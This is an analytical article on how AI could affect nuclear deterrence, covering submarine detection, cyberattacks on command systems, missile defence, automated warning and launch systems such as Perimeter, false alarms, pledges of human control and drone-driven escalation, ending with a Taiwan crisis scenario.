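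Submarines can also use recordings of their own sound as decoys, and their navies can jam or sabotage sensors. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that one submarine might carry as many as 200 warheads, so missing a single submarine could ruin the attack. He cited the researcher Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least another 20 years. Such forecasts are uncertain because navies keep their best methods secret and AI might find a kind of signal that nobody has thought to look for. The Soviet experience also shows that a submarine force can become vulnerable without its owner noticing.

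### Cyberattacks on nuclear command

An attacker who couldn't find every weapon might try to block the order to fire them. Malicious software could shut down communications, feed false data to warning sensors or make commanders doubt real data. AI models have become very good at finding flaws in software, so this threat is growing faster than the threat to submarines. Pimpale thinks AI is more likely to delay or confuse a warning system than to take it over completely.

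Nuclear powers can keep critical computers off outside networks and use codes printed on paper. Isolation can be breached, as when the Stuxnet program damaged centrifuges in an isolated Iranian plant, probably after someone carried it in on a portable drive. But unlike an attack meant to support a first strike, Stuxnet had months to work and could fail on some machines without causing a disaster for its makers.

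The effects of a cyberattack are also temporary. The political scientist James Fearon points out in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) that engineers can repair communications, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons before the repairs were finished. And cutting communications might not prevent retaliation. Each British missile submarine, for example, carries a sealed letter from the prime minister with instructions in case an attack destroys the government.

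An attacker can't rehearse a cyberattack on the real system without risking discovery. A routine software update could also remove the flaw the attack depends on, and the attacker might not find out until the war had begun. A cyberattack could still help as part of a larger plan, since ten minutes of confusion matter a great deal when missiles take 30 minutes to arrive.

### Missile defence and Golden Dome

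Missile defence is more likely to stop the few missiles that survive a first strike than a full attack. In the example with 100 launchers, suppose each survivor fires a missile with one warhead and the defence stops 80 per cent of them. Each launcher then has a 1 per cent chance of surviving and getting its warhead through (0.05 × 0.2). The chance that no warhead arrives rises from 0.6 to 37 per cent, the same as if the first strike had been 99 per cent effective and there were no defence. A mediocre defence can therefore alarm a rival that could easily overwhelm it with a full attack.

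If each missile carried six warheads, the chance would be about 2 per cent. This is one reason to try to hit missiles in the first few minutes of flight, before they release their warheads. President Trump's Golden Dome plan, which he priced at $175 billion in May 2025, includes interceptors in orbit for that purpose. The United States has 44 ground-based interceptors against long-range missiles, enough to stop at most a small North Korean attack.

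AI could help radars tell warheads from decoys and help assign interceptors quickly. Press adds that more sensitive radars let each ship defend a far larger area and fire again if its first shot misses. But interceptors in orbit keep moving, so most would be too far away to stop a missile when it takes off. If one in 1,000 were close enough, stopping ten missiles launched together from one place would take 10,000 interceptors in orbit, even if none failed.

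Pimpale argues that AI could make large numbers of interceptors affordable by the mid-2030s. If a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor costs $10 million, the defender runs out of money first. But he thinks a country with a large lead in AI could cut the cost of its military hardware tenfold or more while its rival's costs stayed the same. If an interceptor cost $100,000, a tenth of the price of the rival's missile, building more of them would make sense.

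This comparison works only for interceptors that can be stationed where they are needed. If 1,000 must be in orbit for each missile, they cost $100 million per missile even at $100,000 each. His evidence for the fall in costs is also thin. He uses the accounts of two American rocket companies, in which research, development and administration make up roughly half to two-thirds of spending. If AI did all that work for free, total costs would fall by the same share, and the rest of the saving would have to come from cheaper parts and production. He expects parts to become cheaper too, because much of their price also covers design and testing, but a state would still have to build and launch tens of thousands of machines in view of its rival.

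### Decoys, more warheads and an untestable plan

Fearon argues that a well-prepared nuclear power could defeat even an attacker with superhuman AI. A disarming strike requires thousands of steps to go right, and the attacker can't test them all together. It can practise following submarines one at a time, but it can't practise sinking them all within minutes while also destroying hundreds of launchers. It would have to rely on simulations, and if a simulation shares a wrong assumption with the plan, it won't reveal the error however many runs succeed.

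The defender can quite cheaply make its launchers harder to target. It can choose their routes at random, so that no AI can predict them from past behaviour. It can also build decoys. If 400 convincing decoys travel with 100 real launchers, an attacker who wants to put two warheads on every target needs 1,000 warheads instead of 200. Adding real warheads has a similar effect, and unlike decoys, any that survive can do damage.

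Fearon draws on Edward Geist, a researcher at the American think tank RAND, whose *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023) examines how AI could help the side hiding its forces. A defender can test a decoy against its own recognition software and change the decoy's shape, heat or radio signals until the software can't tell it from a launcher. Software could also generate realistic radio traffic for units that don't exist. Geist argues that combining data from many sensors may become a problem no computer can solve once an enemy adds false signals.

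It is hard to judge how well limits on computing protect nuclear forces hidden among decoys. The attacker only has to solve the problem its enemy has actually created, not every possible version of it, and years of surveillance may give it information that no decoy can fake. But the attacker must tell real weapons from decoys almost without error. The defender doesn't know which features the attacker's software uses, so some decoys will fail, but it may only need a few to succeed. The attacker's need for near-perfect accuracy is therefore a stronger argument for the defender than any limit on computing.

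Lieber and Press reply that countermeasures often create new weaknesses. A launcher that avoids coastal roads to escape offshore drones has fewer places to hide, and one that stops using its radio is harder to find but may miss an order. Attackers are also usually richer than their victims, and the victim has to counter every sensor at once, including those it doesn't know about. These points are persuasive for poor countries but less so for a large power that can combine silos, trucks and submarines, and Press thinks a careful state can still build a survivable force without major expansion.

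Even if defences and sensors improved enormously, states would have other ways to deliver a bomb. Russia developed the Poseidon torpedo at least partly because it feared American missile defences. Fearon imagines smuggled weapons, or missile submarines in large lakes that enemy navies can't enter. Some of these responses would themselves be dangerous, because a bomb hidden in a foreign city is harder to guard than one in a silo.

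Fearon's argument is weakest if one side advances too quickly for the other to respond. Decoys are cheap, but a new class of submarine takes a decade or more to develop, so a sudden breakthrough in detection could leave an old force exposed for a time. The attacker would still have to recognise the opportunity, trust a new system with a short track record, and strike before the defender adapted.

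### Fear of a weakness that may not exist

Johnson argues that a state can become dangerous if it merely believes that an enemy could disarm it. This is worth taking seriously because an attacker needs to be almost certain of success, while a defender may panic at even a small chance of being disarmed. If experts on both sides put the chance of a successful disarming strike at 10 per cent, no sensible leader would order one, but the potential victim would still have to worry.

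A government can examine its own tracking software but can only guess at its rival's, so doubt about AI doesn't reassure both sides equally. John Shanahan, a retired American general who led the Pentagon's AI centre, warns in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* that AI able to locate submarines reliably could erode a state's confidence that it could retaliate. A rumour of such a system might also erode some of that confidence, and would be very difficult to disprove.

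History only partly supports the claim. Poseidon is good evidence that fear can drive an arms race, since American defences were nowhere near capable of stopping a Russian attack. But China lived for decades with a small arsenal that the United States might have destroyed, and for most of that time it didn't rush to build more weapons or put them on high alert. Chinese leaders seem to have believed that even a modest risk of losing a city would deter an attacker. When the Soviet Union discovered that its submarines were vulnerable, it improved them and changed where they patrolled rather than starting a war.

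So perceived weakness seems to lead states first to build more weapons and hide them better. Johnson claims that it raises the risk of a nuclear first strike, but for that it would also have to make frightened leaders fire first or adopt risky practices such as launch on warning, which means firing when sensors report an attack, before it lands. Fearon considers a planned first strike unlikely and worries more about a severe crisis in which each side fears that the other is about to attack. Leaders in such a crisis would have little time to check whether an alarming report about enemy AI was true.

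### China, Russia and North Korea

Russia has the least reason to fear a disarming strike. It has about 300 land-based missile launchers, as well as submarines and bombers. Even if an attacker had an independent 99 per cent chance of destroying each land-based launcher, it would have only a 5 per cent chance of destroying all 300. Russia also has a huge territory, strong air defences and nearby seas where its navy can protect its submarines. Its leaders have long feared American precision weapons and missile defence, but those fears are therefore a poor measure of the actual danger.

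A decade ago China had good reason to doubt that it could retaliate after a first strike, but it has less reason each year. In *US strategy and force posture for an era of nuclear tripolarity* (2023), Lieber and Press expected China to double its force of about 350 deliverable warheads within a few years, and its total stockpile has since reached around 620. It has also built more than 300 new silos. Some are probably empty, but an attacker who can't tell which would need over 600 warheads to aim two at each silo, about 40 per cent of the number New START allowed the United States to deploy. But China's submarines are still relatively noisy, and they have to pass between islands watched by American allies to reach the open Pacific. Golden Dome could also revive China's doubts, because a missile defence too weak to stop Russia might still stop what was left of a smaller Chinese force.

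North Korea is the most exposed of the three. 38 North's *Does North Korea Really Have So Few ICBMs?* (2025) cites an American intelligence estimate from May 2025 that the country had deployed ten or fewer intercontinental missiles, but counts 17 to 21 launchers that appear complete. If an attacker had a 95 per cent chance of destroying each of 20 launchers, it would have a 36 per cent chance of destroying them all. At 99 per cent per launcher, that chance rises to 82 per cent. North Korea is also small, has few good roads and is less able than Russia or China to keep out American drones.

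North Korea hides its missile launchers underground. Its missile bases usually lie in narrow mountain valleys, where CSIS has identified networks of tunnels for the launch trucks. An intelligence estimate projected that North Korea would have 50 intercontinental missiles by 2035. The country also has many shorter-range missiles that can hit South Korea and Japan, and its artillery can shell Seoul without nuclear weapons. An American president would therefore have to consider that an ally's capital could be destroyed even if a strike protected every American city.

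## How fear of a first strike leads to automated warning and launch

A state that doubts its nuclear weapons would survive an attack can make them harder to destroy, but that takes years. It can also prepare to fire them sooner, which mostly requires new orders and faster computers. The usual method is launch on warning. If even that seems too slow, the state can use pre-delegation, which means giving subordinates or machines authority in advance to use weapons under set conditions. It can also rely more on software to detect an attack and decide how to respond.

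### Minutes to decide

Suppose a missile takes 30 minutes to arrive. The warning crew needs five minutes to confirm the launch and five more to brief the country's leaders, and the missile forces need eight minutes to receive an order and fire. That leaves the leaders 12 minutes to decide. But a missile from a submarine near the coast might arrive in 12 minutes, which is less than the 18 minutes the other steps take. Launch on warning cannot work then, and the leaders may die before they give any order.

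Pre-delegation lets an officer outside the capital retaliate if a first strike leaves national leaders unable to give the order. According to Schwartz and Horowitz's *Out of the Loop* (2025), American presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan delegated launch authority in various circumstances. The drawback is that more people can start a nuclear war, and some of them may know very little about what is happening elsewhere.

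AI could make pre-delegation less necessary. If software cut the ten minutes of confirming and briefing to two minutes, the leaders would have 20 minutes to decide in the first case and two in the second. Horowitz (2026) argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that faster detection could buy time for slower, more careful thought. The leaders gain only if they use the extra minutes to question the warning, which is harder if the software saved the time by doing the checking itself.

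Fear of a first strike doesn't always lead to launch on warning. China long did without it, partly because it lacked the satellites and radars to detect an attack in time. The Pentagon says China is now moving towards launch on warning, even though its forces are becoming larger and less vulnerable to a first strike. The link is clearer in North Korea, where a law adopted in September 2022 requires a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangers the country's command system. The law does not mention computers, so "automatically" may mean that officers already have orders to launch in that case.

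### Perimeter

The Soviet Union went further than any other state is known to have gone. Its Perimeter system, also called Dead Hand, was supposed to ensure retaliation even if an American attack killed the Soviet leadership. Schwartz and Horowitz describe it as working in four steps:

1. Someone switches the system on.
2. Sensors that measure radiation, ground tremors and air pressure look for a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory.
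3. If they detect one, the system checks whether it still has a communications link to the leadership.
4. If the link is dead, the system assumes the leaders are too, and transfers launch authority to a lower-level official in a protected bunker.

Horowitz's 2026 article gives a slightly different sequence, which he says most accounts support. Perimeter alerts the General Staff and waits for a response. If none comes, it passes launch authority to local commanders and fires rockets that transmit the launch order. Scholars disagree about how Perimeter worked and whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed it, and much of the evidence comes from interviews with former Soviet officials in the early 1990s. The most important uncertainty is whether the rockets could launch without approval from someone in the bunker. The commander of Russia's missile forces said in 2011 that Perimeter was still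 in service.

Perimeter may have been safer than launch on warning in one respect. It reacted to explosions, so a false radar signal could not set it off. A Soviet leader who doubted a warning could have switched Perimeter on and waited, knowing that retaliation would follow if the attack was real. A mistaken launch would have required the sensors to report an explosion that was not an attack just as communications failed. That combination was unlikely, but a serious accident at a nuclear base might have produced it.

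Because the Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret, the system could reassure Soviet leaders but could not deter American ones. In 2019, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin proposed that the United States build an openly acknowledged equivalent that used AI. They argued that hypersonic missiles, stealthy cruise missiles and nuclear-armed underwater drones left people too little time to respond. Very few other specialists agree. The United States has submarines that can retaliate days after an attack, so it needs such a system less than almost any other country.

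### The false alarm of 1983

On 26 September 1983, the Soviet satellite warning system, Oko, reported that the United States had launched missiles. The officer on duty, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, judged that the computer was wrong and reported a malfunction to his superiors. The satellites had probably mistaken sunlight on high clouds for the flame of a rocket.

Petrov had no proof that the warning was false, but the system showed only five missiles, and he thought a real American attack would involve hundreds. He also knew that Oko was new, and ground radars had not detected anything. Horowitz writes that nuclear war could easily have resulted if Petrov had trusted the machine. That may be too strong, because other officers and the Soviet leaders would still have had to accept the warning. But the Soviet Union had shot down a South Korean airliner less than four weeks earlier,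 relations with the United States were terrible, and the leaders would have had only minutes to look for the error.

Modern image-recognition software might well have distinguished sunlight from a rocket. But unless its designers had anticipated the case, it would have been less likely than a person to discount the warning because five missiles were too few for a plausible first strike. Other false alarms had different causes. An American warning centre mistook a training tape for a real attack in 1979, and a faulty computer chip produced false warnings in 1980. In 1995 Russian radars detected a Norwegian research rocket that resembled an American missile. Software trained to ignore sunlit clouds would not have prevented the 1979 and 1980 errors.

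Developers also lack real examples to train on, since nobody has ever launched a large nuclear attack. They have to use simulated attacks, which contain only the signs that their designers expect.

### How much to believe an alarm

Missile warning has the same problem as the Patriot batteries in Iraq. Real attacks are so rare that most alarms can be false even when the sensors are accurate. Suppose an attack has a 1 in 10,000 chance on a given day, the sensors catch 99 per cent of attacks, and they give a false alarm on 1 in 1,000 days without an attack. Over a million days, they would detect 99 of 100 attacks and raise about 1,000 false alarms. Only 99 of about 1,099 alarms, or 9 per cent, would be real.

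| Change to the example | Chance that an alarm means an attack |
|---|---|
| None | 9% |
| Sensors catch every attack | 9% |
| A tenth as many false alarms | 50% |
| Two independent systems must both raise the alarm | 99% |
| Two systems must agree, but one false alarm in ten fools both | 49% |
| Attacks have a 1 in 1,000,000 chance each day | 0.1% |
| Attacks have a 1 in 100 chance each day | 91% |

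Reducing false alarms makes an alarm much more reliable, while catching more attacks hardly helps. Even after a tenfold reduction in false alarms, though, an alarm is still wrong half the time. Adding a second warning system helps most if it works on different principles, such as a radar that checks a satellite's warning. If AI combines the data from both into a single assessment, an error in that software could undo much of the benefit.

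An officer who hears that the system is 99 per cent accurate may conclude that an alarm is 99 per cent likely to be real, when in the original example it is 91 per cent likely to be false. Fear makes this worse. If leaders in a crisis believe an attack has a 1 in 100 chance each day, they will think an alarm is 91 per cent likely to be real. If the true chance is still 1 in 10,000, they will be badly wrong, even though their sensors work as before and their calculation is correct.

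### When states trust machines too much or too little

Horowitz theorized in 2026 that the more confident a state is that it can retaliate, the less it will risk on AI in its nuclear forces. The United States can therefore keep older, slower procedures that it trusts. Like Johnson, he thinks North Korea and perhaps Pakistan would be more tempted to automate.

The danger depends on whether people's trust in the software matches its reliability. Horowitz describes three stages of trust in a new technology. At first people expect too much of it and miss its errors, a tendency called automation bias. Accidents and disappointments then make them distrust it, even after it has improved. With enough experience, their expectations come to match what it can do.

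In experiments by the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, people monitoring a system with a highly but not perfectly reliable automated aid did worse than people with no aid. They missed events that the aid did not report, and followed its advice even when their training and fully reliable instruments contradicted it. A warning officer with very good software might likewise perform worse than one with none.

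Distrust of new technology can also be dangerous. In the American Civil War, Union generals preferred familiar muzzle-loading rifles to repeating rifles that already worked well, and their army probably suffered for it. A commander who ignored software that had correctly identified a false alarm could make a far worse mistake. But Horowitz thinks slightly too little trust may be useful in missile warning, because it encourages people to keep checking the software.

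Horowitz expects most armed forces to be cautious because they want weapons that work, they test important systems strictly, and their leaders dislike giving up control over whether a war escalates. In 2016, while the United States was developing its B-21 bomber, the general in charge of the country's nuclear bombers said he wanted a crew on board, particularly because the aircraft would carry nuclear weapons. Horowitz asks why an armed force that understood the risk of accidents would fully automate its warning system.

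This argument is strong against handing launch decisions to a machine all at once, but weaker against a gradual change. A state might introduce software to sort satellite images, then to rank threats, then to recommend responses. Each change could pass its tests while officers slowly lost the habit of doing the work themselves. Armed forces have also cut tests short, as with the V-22 Osprey.

Russia is a difficult case for the theory. Its forces are very hard to destroy, yet it kept Perimeter and is building an uncrewed nuclear torpedo. Horowitz points to Russia's sense of conventional inferiority. That is plausible, but if a state's confidence can differ this much from its strength, outsiders need evidence of what its leaders believe. Otherwise they can explain any risky programme afterwards by assuming its leaders were afraid.

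Horowitz adds that autocrats may accept more risk because they distrust their own officers. Software could reduce the number of people who might disobey a launch order, but it would also remove people who, like Petrov, might rightly refuse to pass on a warning.

### Poseidon

Poseidon, the clearest example of an uncrewed nuclear weapon, is a torpedo about 24 metres long with its own nuclear reactor. Russia intends it to cross an ocean and destroy a coastal target. Its reported range is 10,000 kilometres and its reported maximum depth is 1,000 metres, which would put it beyond the reach of many anti-submarine weapons (Nilsen, 2026, *Russia's doomsday submarine sets sail for the first time*). SIPRI says it will reportedly operate autonomously once deployed.

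Poseidon would need autonomy mainly to navigate, because radio signals hardly penetrate deep water. If people choose the target before launch, it is no more an autonomous weapon by the Pentagon's definition than a cruise missile is. But a Russian expert quoted by the Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *核弹头+核动力！“波塞冬”鱼雷将成俄军水下反击王牌* (2026), says it could also attack groups of warships. Warships move, so Poseidon might have to find them by itself. The expert also says it could wait motionless in the ocean until it received a signal to start its mission.

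Russia is still testing Poseidon, its nuclear-powered underwater drone. After a test in October 2025, President Putin said that a Poseidon had run its reactor for the first time after leaving a submarine. In July 2026 he said that work was in its final stage and that the weapon would then go on combat duty (Петров, 2026, *Беспилотный подводный аппарат "Посейдон" вскоре поставят на боевое дежурство*). The *Khabarovsk*, the first submarine in a class built to carry the weapon, can reportedly hold six. It began sea trials on 17 August 2026, six years after it was supposed to enter service. Specialists cited by Lenta.ru expect the first Poseidons to go on duty by the end of the 2020s (*Российский ядерный «Посейдон» подежурит где-то в океане*, 2026).

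At the 60 to 70 knots that Russian sources claim, Poseidon would take more than three days to travel 10,000 kilometres. That is too slow for a surprise attack on missile silos, and Nilsen calls it a second-strike weapon. It could calm a crisis, because a Russian leader who trusted it would have less reason to launch on warning. But because the journey is so long, governments might agree to a ceasefire while Poseidon was on its way, and they might be unable to recall it. Nobody can recall a ballistic missile either, but it lands within about half an hour.

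### Using automation to make a threat believable

A state might also automate its weapons to frighten an opponent. A threat to start a nuclear war against a country that can retaliate is hard to believe, because carrying it out would be suicidal. Schelling proposed creating a risk of war that the threatening state could not fully control. In a game of chicken, where two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses, a driver can win by visibly throwing away the steering wheel. Handing the launch decision to a computer might similarly force an opponent to back down.

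Schwartz and Horowitz tested this idea on 800 British citizens in September 2023, about 1,060 more in February 2024, and 117 members of the British parliament in October 2024. Participants read a scenario set in 2030 in which Russia had invaded Estonia, a NATO member. Putin had warned NATO, without mentioning nuclear weapons, not to use missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces. After answering questions about this scenario, participants read a second version in which Putin threatened to launch at least one nuclear weapon if NATO used them. Some read that Putin would decide whether to launch, while others read that an AI system would launch automatically and that British and American intelligence had confirmed it was switched on. The members of parliament read both forms of the threat, in random order.

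An explicit nuclear threat had a large effect on the public, whether a person or a machine controlled the launch. In the first experiment, the share who thought Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the line rose from 35 to 56 per cent, and support for crossing it fell from 54 to 45 per cent. Automation had smaller and less consistent effects.

| Effect of automation, compared with a threat under Putin's control | Public, 2023 | Public, 2024 | Members of parliament |
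|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear use seems more likely | Yes, by 12 points | Yes | No clear difference (39.1% against 38.5%) |
| Less support for crossing Putin's line | Yes | No statistically significant difference | Yes, by about 9 points |
| Accidental launch seems more likely | Yes, by 13 points | Yes | No clear difference (28.2% against 26.3%) |

The 2023 version stated that a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision. Schwartz and Horowitz dropped that sentence from the later experiments to make the test harder, which may be why one result weakened.

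Members of parliament were more willing to back down even though they did not think an automated launch was more likely. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the members may have been less sure of their estimates, or that an unprecedented threat would be easier to cite as an excuse for retreating. Both explanations are plausible, but a difference of nine percentage points in a group of 117 is only about ten people, and the other two comparisons found no clear difference. Members answering a survey also face none of the pressure from allies that a cabinet would face in a real crisis.

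The experiments also took for granted that a state could prove its system exists, which is the hardest part of making such a threat. A state would be unlikely to show its enemy the software, and it would be tempted to bluff. In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (2026), Schwartz and Horowitz reply that a threat can work without being fully believed, since even a modest chance that it is real may be enough. They consider the effects meaningful but modest, and think most leaders are unlikely to automate nuclear use. Their evidence supports that view. It shows some temptation to automate, but a leader could get most of the benefit from an ordinary explicit threat while keeping control of the weapons.

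### Promises to keep people in control

Four nuclear powers have endorsed human control over the use of nuclear weapons. In August 2022, the United States, Britain and France promised to keep "human control and involvement" in all actions critical to informing and executing decisions on nuclear use. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons".

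The American promise of 2022 is broader than the Biden-Xi statement, because "informing" a decision covers early warning and intelligence. Under the Biden-Xi statement, software could run the whole warning system and recommend a strike, as long as a person gave the order. The Trump administration repeated the 2022 promise in May 2026, and Congress has considered a binding ban on AI launch decisions.

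Russia's position is vaguer. In December 2024 it told the United Nations that it considered human control an important limit on AI in weapons but opposed putting phrases such as "meaningful human control" into international agreements because they have no clear legal definition. In 2026 it said human involvement and judgement play a decisive role in its nuclear forces, with strict oversight by its top leaders. Perimeter could arguably fit that description, since leaders would switch it on and an officer might make the final decision.

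India and Pakistan have made similar statements, according to the Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, so seven of the nine nuclear powers now support some form of human control. But they have not agreed on definitions or limits for AI in nuclear operations, the major powers are not discussing how to apply the principle, and compliance is hard to check.

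### Why a human in the loop may not be enough

A person is "in the loop" if a weapon can't attack without their approval, and "on the loop" if they can only intervene to stop it. *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (Kimball, 2026) calls keeping a human in the loop necessary but insufficient. Leaders might have a few minutes to choose from a list of responses written by software, relying on information that software had also selected. They would make the decision, but might never see the evidence against the warning or an option that the software had left out. *Addressing the Growing Threats Posed by AI in Nuclear Operations* (Arms Control Association, 2026) cites retired general John Shanahan's warning that AI which combines many sources into one coherent picture may create "false confidence".

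In *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (2024), nuclear policy specialists Alice Saltini and Yanliang Pan argue that states should set a limit on the risk of accidental launch instead of only requiring that a person be involved. They suggest a ceiling of 1 in 10 million per year. To check whether a system met it, engineers would list everything that could start an accident and estimate how often each safeguard would fail, as they do for nuclear reactors.

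Suppose software produces false evidence of an attack once a year. Backup systems fail to correct it one time in 1,000, operators miss it one time in 100, and leaders then order a launch one time in 100. Multiplying these gives a yearly risk of mistaken launch of 1 in 10 million, which is the ceiling. If operators come to trust the software so much that they miss half of the errors that reach them, the risk rises to 1 in 200,000, or 50 times the ceiling, even though the number of people in the loop hasn't changed.

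Nobody has good figures to put into this method. Engineers can test a backup system thousands of times, but they can't observe how often a president would order a launch after a false warning. The safeguards may also fail together, because the tension that leads operators to believe an alarm affects leaders too. Saltini and Pan accept that states may be unable to measure the risk with confidence, but they think trying would still be useful if it showed governments how little a promise of human control guarantees.

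Kimball also recommends that states stop planning for prompt retaliation. Leaders who did not intend to fire within minutes could wait to learn whether an alarm was real. Russia and the United States could do this more safely than North Korea, because enough of their weapons would probably survive a first strike to retaliate later. For a similar reason, Schwartz and Horowitz recommend strengthening second-strike forces. Doing so by adding missiles, however, could worsen the arms race.

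## How fast conventional fighting could turn nuclear

A nuclear war could also grow out of a conventional one that neither side meant to escalate. Strategists call escalation inadvertent when a state's deliberate acts affect the enemy in ways the state did not foresee. AI-enabled weapons could contribute to this if automated forces react to each other faster than leaders can intervene, or if attacks on conventional targets damage nuclear forces. Governments might also take more risks with uncrewed machines.

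### Machines reacting to machines

*Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (Altmann and Sauer, 2017) describes a hypothetical severe crisis in which two swarms of armed drones operate close to each other. Each swarm's software has a fraction of a second to respond to signs of an attack, by evading or by firing back before it loses its drones. A glint of sunlight, a sudden turn or a malfunction could start the shooting. Neither side could test for this beforehand, because it could not include its enemy's software in its exercises.

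A civilian example comes from Amazon, where in 2011 two booksellers used software to price the same biology textbook. One program kept its price just below the other's, while the other kept its price about 27 per cent above the first's. Each rule was harmless by itself, but together they raised the price to $23.7 million before one of the sellers intervened.

Weapons could follow similar rules. Suppose the fighting starts with ten drones, each side answers with 20 per cent more drones than the enemy has just sent, and each answer takes five seconds. After two minutes, the next wave would contain nearly 800 drones. If people made the decisions and needed a minute for each, it would contain 14. If the software answered with 20 per cent fewer drones, the fight would end after about 50 drones in total, however fast it went. The danger depends on the rule as well as the speed, but a commander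 who fears losing the first exchange will prefer the rule that sends more drones.

Altmann and Sauer, like Johnson, cite the flash crash of 6 May 2010. A large fund's program sold contracts on American shares regardless of price, and high-speed trading programs rapidly traded them with one another as prices fell. An exchange's safety mechanism then paused trading in the contracts for five seconds. Buyers returned, most share prices soon recovered, and the exchanges cancelled thousands of trades made at absurd prices. Nobody could impose such a pause on two hostile armies or undo the sinking of a ship.

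In other respects the comparison exaggerates the danger. A trade takes a tiny fraction of a second, but drones have to fly to their targets, and a fleet would soon run out of drones. Drone software is also not connected to nuclear missiles. A battle between swarms could sink ships within minutes, but political leaders would still have to decide whether to use nuclear weapons. The more realistic fear is that they would face that decision in a much larger war than the one they had approved. No two armies have yet fought a battle between large autonomous swarms, so all of this rests on reasoning and analogy.

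### Conventional attacks that damage nuclear forces

Entanglement is the mixing of nuclear and conventional forces, sensors or communications, so that an attack on one hits the other. China's DF-26 missile, for example, can carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead. If one DF-26 launcher in five had a nuclear missile and American drones destroyed ten launchers at random, the chance that at least one was nuclear would be 1 − 0.8^10, or 89 per cent. Image-recognition software can learn to identify the launcher, but it can't tell from a picture which warhead the missile carries.

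The American satellites that watch for nuclear missiles also detect conventional ones, so an enemy in a conventional war would have good reason to blind them. The United States would then lose the sensors that could show that no nuclear attack was coming. Altmann and Sauer add that swarms could damage the antennas and sensors that nuclear forces depend on.

Experienced officials may be inclined to attack a rival's battle network, the sensors, communications and software that connect its forces. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes war games in which players with at least ten years' experience in national security received varying information about a rival's AI. The balance of AI capabilities made little difference to how they judged the risk of escalation, but it gave them reasons to attack that network. Johnson warned that China could mistake such an attack for the prelude to a nuclear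 strike.

AI could make entanglement more dangerous by letting an army attack more targets before anyone has checked whether they also have a nuclear role. It could also help planners avoid such targets, but only if their databases record that role correctly.

Ukraine has already used drones to attack systems that Russia would rely on in a nuclear war. In May 2024 it attacked radars that watch for nuclear missiles. On 1 June 2025 it used 117 small drones, smuggled into Russia in trucks, to attack bombers at several air bases. Those bombers launch conventional missiles at Ukraine but also belong to Russia's nuclear forces. Some of the drones reportedly used AI to continue when they lost contact with their pilots. Russia's published doctrine allows a nuclear response to attacks that threaten its ability to retaliate, but Russia responded with conventional weapons.

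So damage to nuclear forces doesn't lead automatically to nuclear war. But Russian leaders could be sure that no Ukrainian nuclear strike would follow, because Ukraine has no nuclear weapons. After an American attack on their radars, Chinese leaders could be much less sure that an American nuclear strike wouldn't follow.

### Taking more risks with uncrewed machines

Altmann and Sauer argue that uncrewed weapons make it more tempting for a government to use force, because it risks fewer of its own people. The opposing view is that the same weapons make incidents less dangerous, because there is no dead crew to avenge. Real incidents offer some support for both views.

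On 20 June 2019 Iran shot down an American surveillance drone worth more than $100 million near the Strait of Hormuz. The two governments disagreed about whether it had entered Iranian airspace. President Trump prepared to strike Iranian targets but called off the attack shortly before it was due to begin. He said the strike might have killed about 150 people, which would have been disproportionate to the loss of an unmanned drone. An Iranian commander said his forces had chosen not to fire at a crewed American aircraft nearby. Both sides treated the absence of a crew as a reason for restraint, but it probably also made Iran more willing to shoot.

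China's seizure of an American underwater drone in 2016 fits this pattern. Chinese sailors took it within sight of the American ship that had come to collect it. They would hardly have seized a boat with American sailors aboard. The dispute ended within days. When a Chinese fighter collided with a crewed American surveillance plane in 2001, the Chinese pilot died and China held the 24 Americans for 11 days. That crisis also ended peacefully, but the two governments had much more to settle.

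However, an incident that begins with a drone may grow to involve crewed aircraft. In February 2018 Israel shot down an Iranian drone that had entered its airspace from Syria, and sent crewed jets to attack the base that had controlled it. Syrian air defences shot down one of the jets. Israel then attacked a dozen Syrian and Iranian targets.

Drones may also make incidents more frequent. In September 2025 about 20 Russian drones entered Poland, a NATO member, and allied fighters shot some of them down. Russia denied that it had meant to attack Poland. Russia would have been far less likely to send 20 crewed bombers. If drone incidents were a third as likely to start a war as incidents with crewed aircraft, but five times as common, the total risk would rise by two-thirds. Nobody knows the real figures, and a few incidents that ended without war can't rule out a small chance that another will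 start one.

### A crisis in the Taiwan Strait

All of these dangers could arise in a single crisis. The scenario below begins like the war game in *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024). Many small vessels from China's maritime militia, a civilian force under military direction, surround an American aircraft carrier and its escorts near Taiwan. The president approves the use of a new AI-enabled weapon, which misfires and kills some of the militia. The stages after the misfire are hypothetical.

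| Stage | Who could stop it | Time available |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The American fleet switches the new weapon to automatic. | The president or the fleet's commander, by requiring human approval or moving the ships away | Hours or days |
| 2. The weapon mistakes a turning boat for an attacker and fires. | A supervisor at a screen | Seconds |
| 3. Chinese drones fire back automatically, and the machines on both sides keep answering. | Either commander, though the first to stop exposes its own forces | Seconds or minutes |
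| 4. The United States prepares to attack missile launchers and radars on the Chinese mainland. | Both governments, by agreeing to a ceasefire | Hours |
| 5. American drones destroy some nuclear missiles along with conventional ones, and a radar that warns of nuclear attack. | Planners, by removing those targets, or a commander who can still recall the drones | Hours, then minutes |
| 6. China disperses its remaining nuclear missiles, and American analysts suspect that it is about to fire them. | Leaders on both sides, by waiting and talking | Probably hours |
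| 7. One side considers a nuclear strike. | Its leader | Minutes to days |

People have the least time at stages 2 and 3, long before anyone considers using nuclear weapons. If each of the seven opportunities to stop the crisis had a 50 per cent chance of working, independently of the others, all seven would fail less than 1 per cent of the time. If nobody could intervene at stages 2 and 3, the remaining opportunities would all fail about 3 per cent of the time. In a real crisis they would not be independent, because each round of deaths would make the next compromise harder.

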